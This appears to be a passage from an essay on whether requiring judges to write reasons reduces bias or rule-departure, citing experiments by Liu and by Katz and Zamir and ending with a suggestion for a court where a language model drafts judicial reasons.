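Courts can change both the timing of written reasons and who writes them. Liu (2018), in *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?*, tested both with serving Chinese judges. In the first study, some judges received material designed to make them dislike the defendant. The material had significantly less influence on judges who had to write their reasons before deciding than on those who went straight to the decision.

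This order gives the reasons a chance to affect the result, but the experiment does not show that they did. In the second study, making judges spend time deliberating had a similar effect, so the benefit may have come from thinking longer. A judge may also have a hunch about the result before starting to write. Still, if dislike of the defendant has less influence, an opinion that doesn't mention that dislike is less misleading.

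Judges may also depart from a rule because it seems unfair, as some may have done in the car accident case. Katz and Zamir (2025), in *Law, Justice and Reason‐Giving*, note that earlier studies of reason-giving examined biases but not this conflict between a formal rule and a fair result. Their four experiments tested whether having to give reasons changes how readily people depart from the rule. They also tested whether a precedent that departs from the rule in a hard case affects a later, easy one, and whether giving reasons alters that effect.

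Such experiments need to examine decisions as well as written opinions. If people follow the rule more often when they must give reasons, "the rule requires this" becomes a more accurate account of their decisions. If they only write better legal arguments and depart from the rule just as often, the requirement has made their explanations more valid but no more faithful.

In Liu's third study, judges delegated the writing, much as some judges have law clerks draft their opinions, and this reinforced their biases. The same could happen in the Shenzhen court, where the judge decides first and a language model drafts the reasons. To reduce this risk, judges could write a few lines of reasons before they decide and give those lines to the model with the case file. The court could still keep most of the time it saves.
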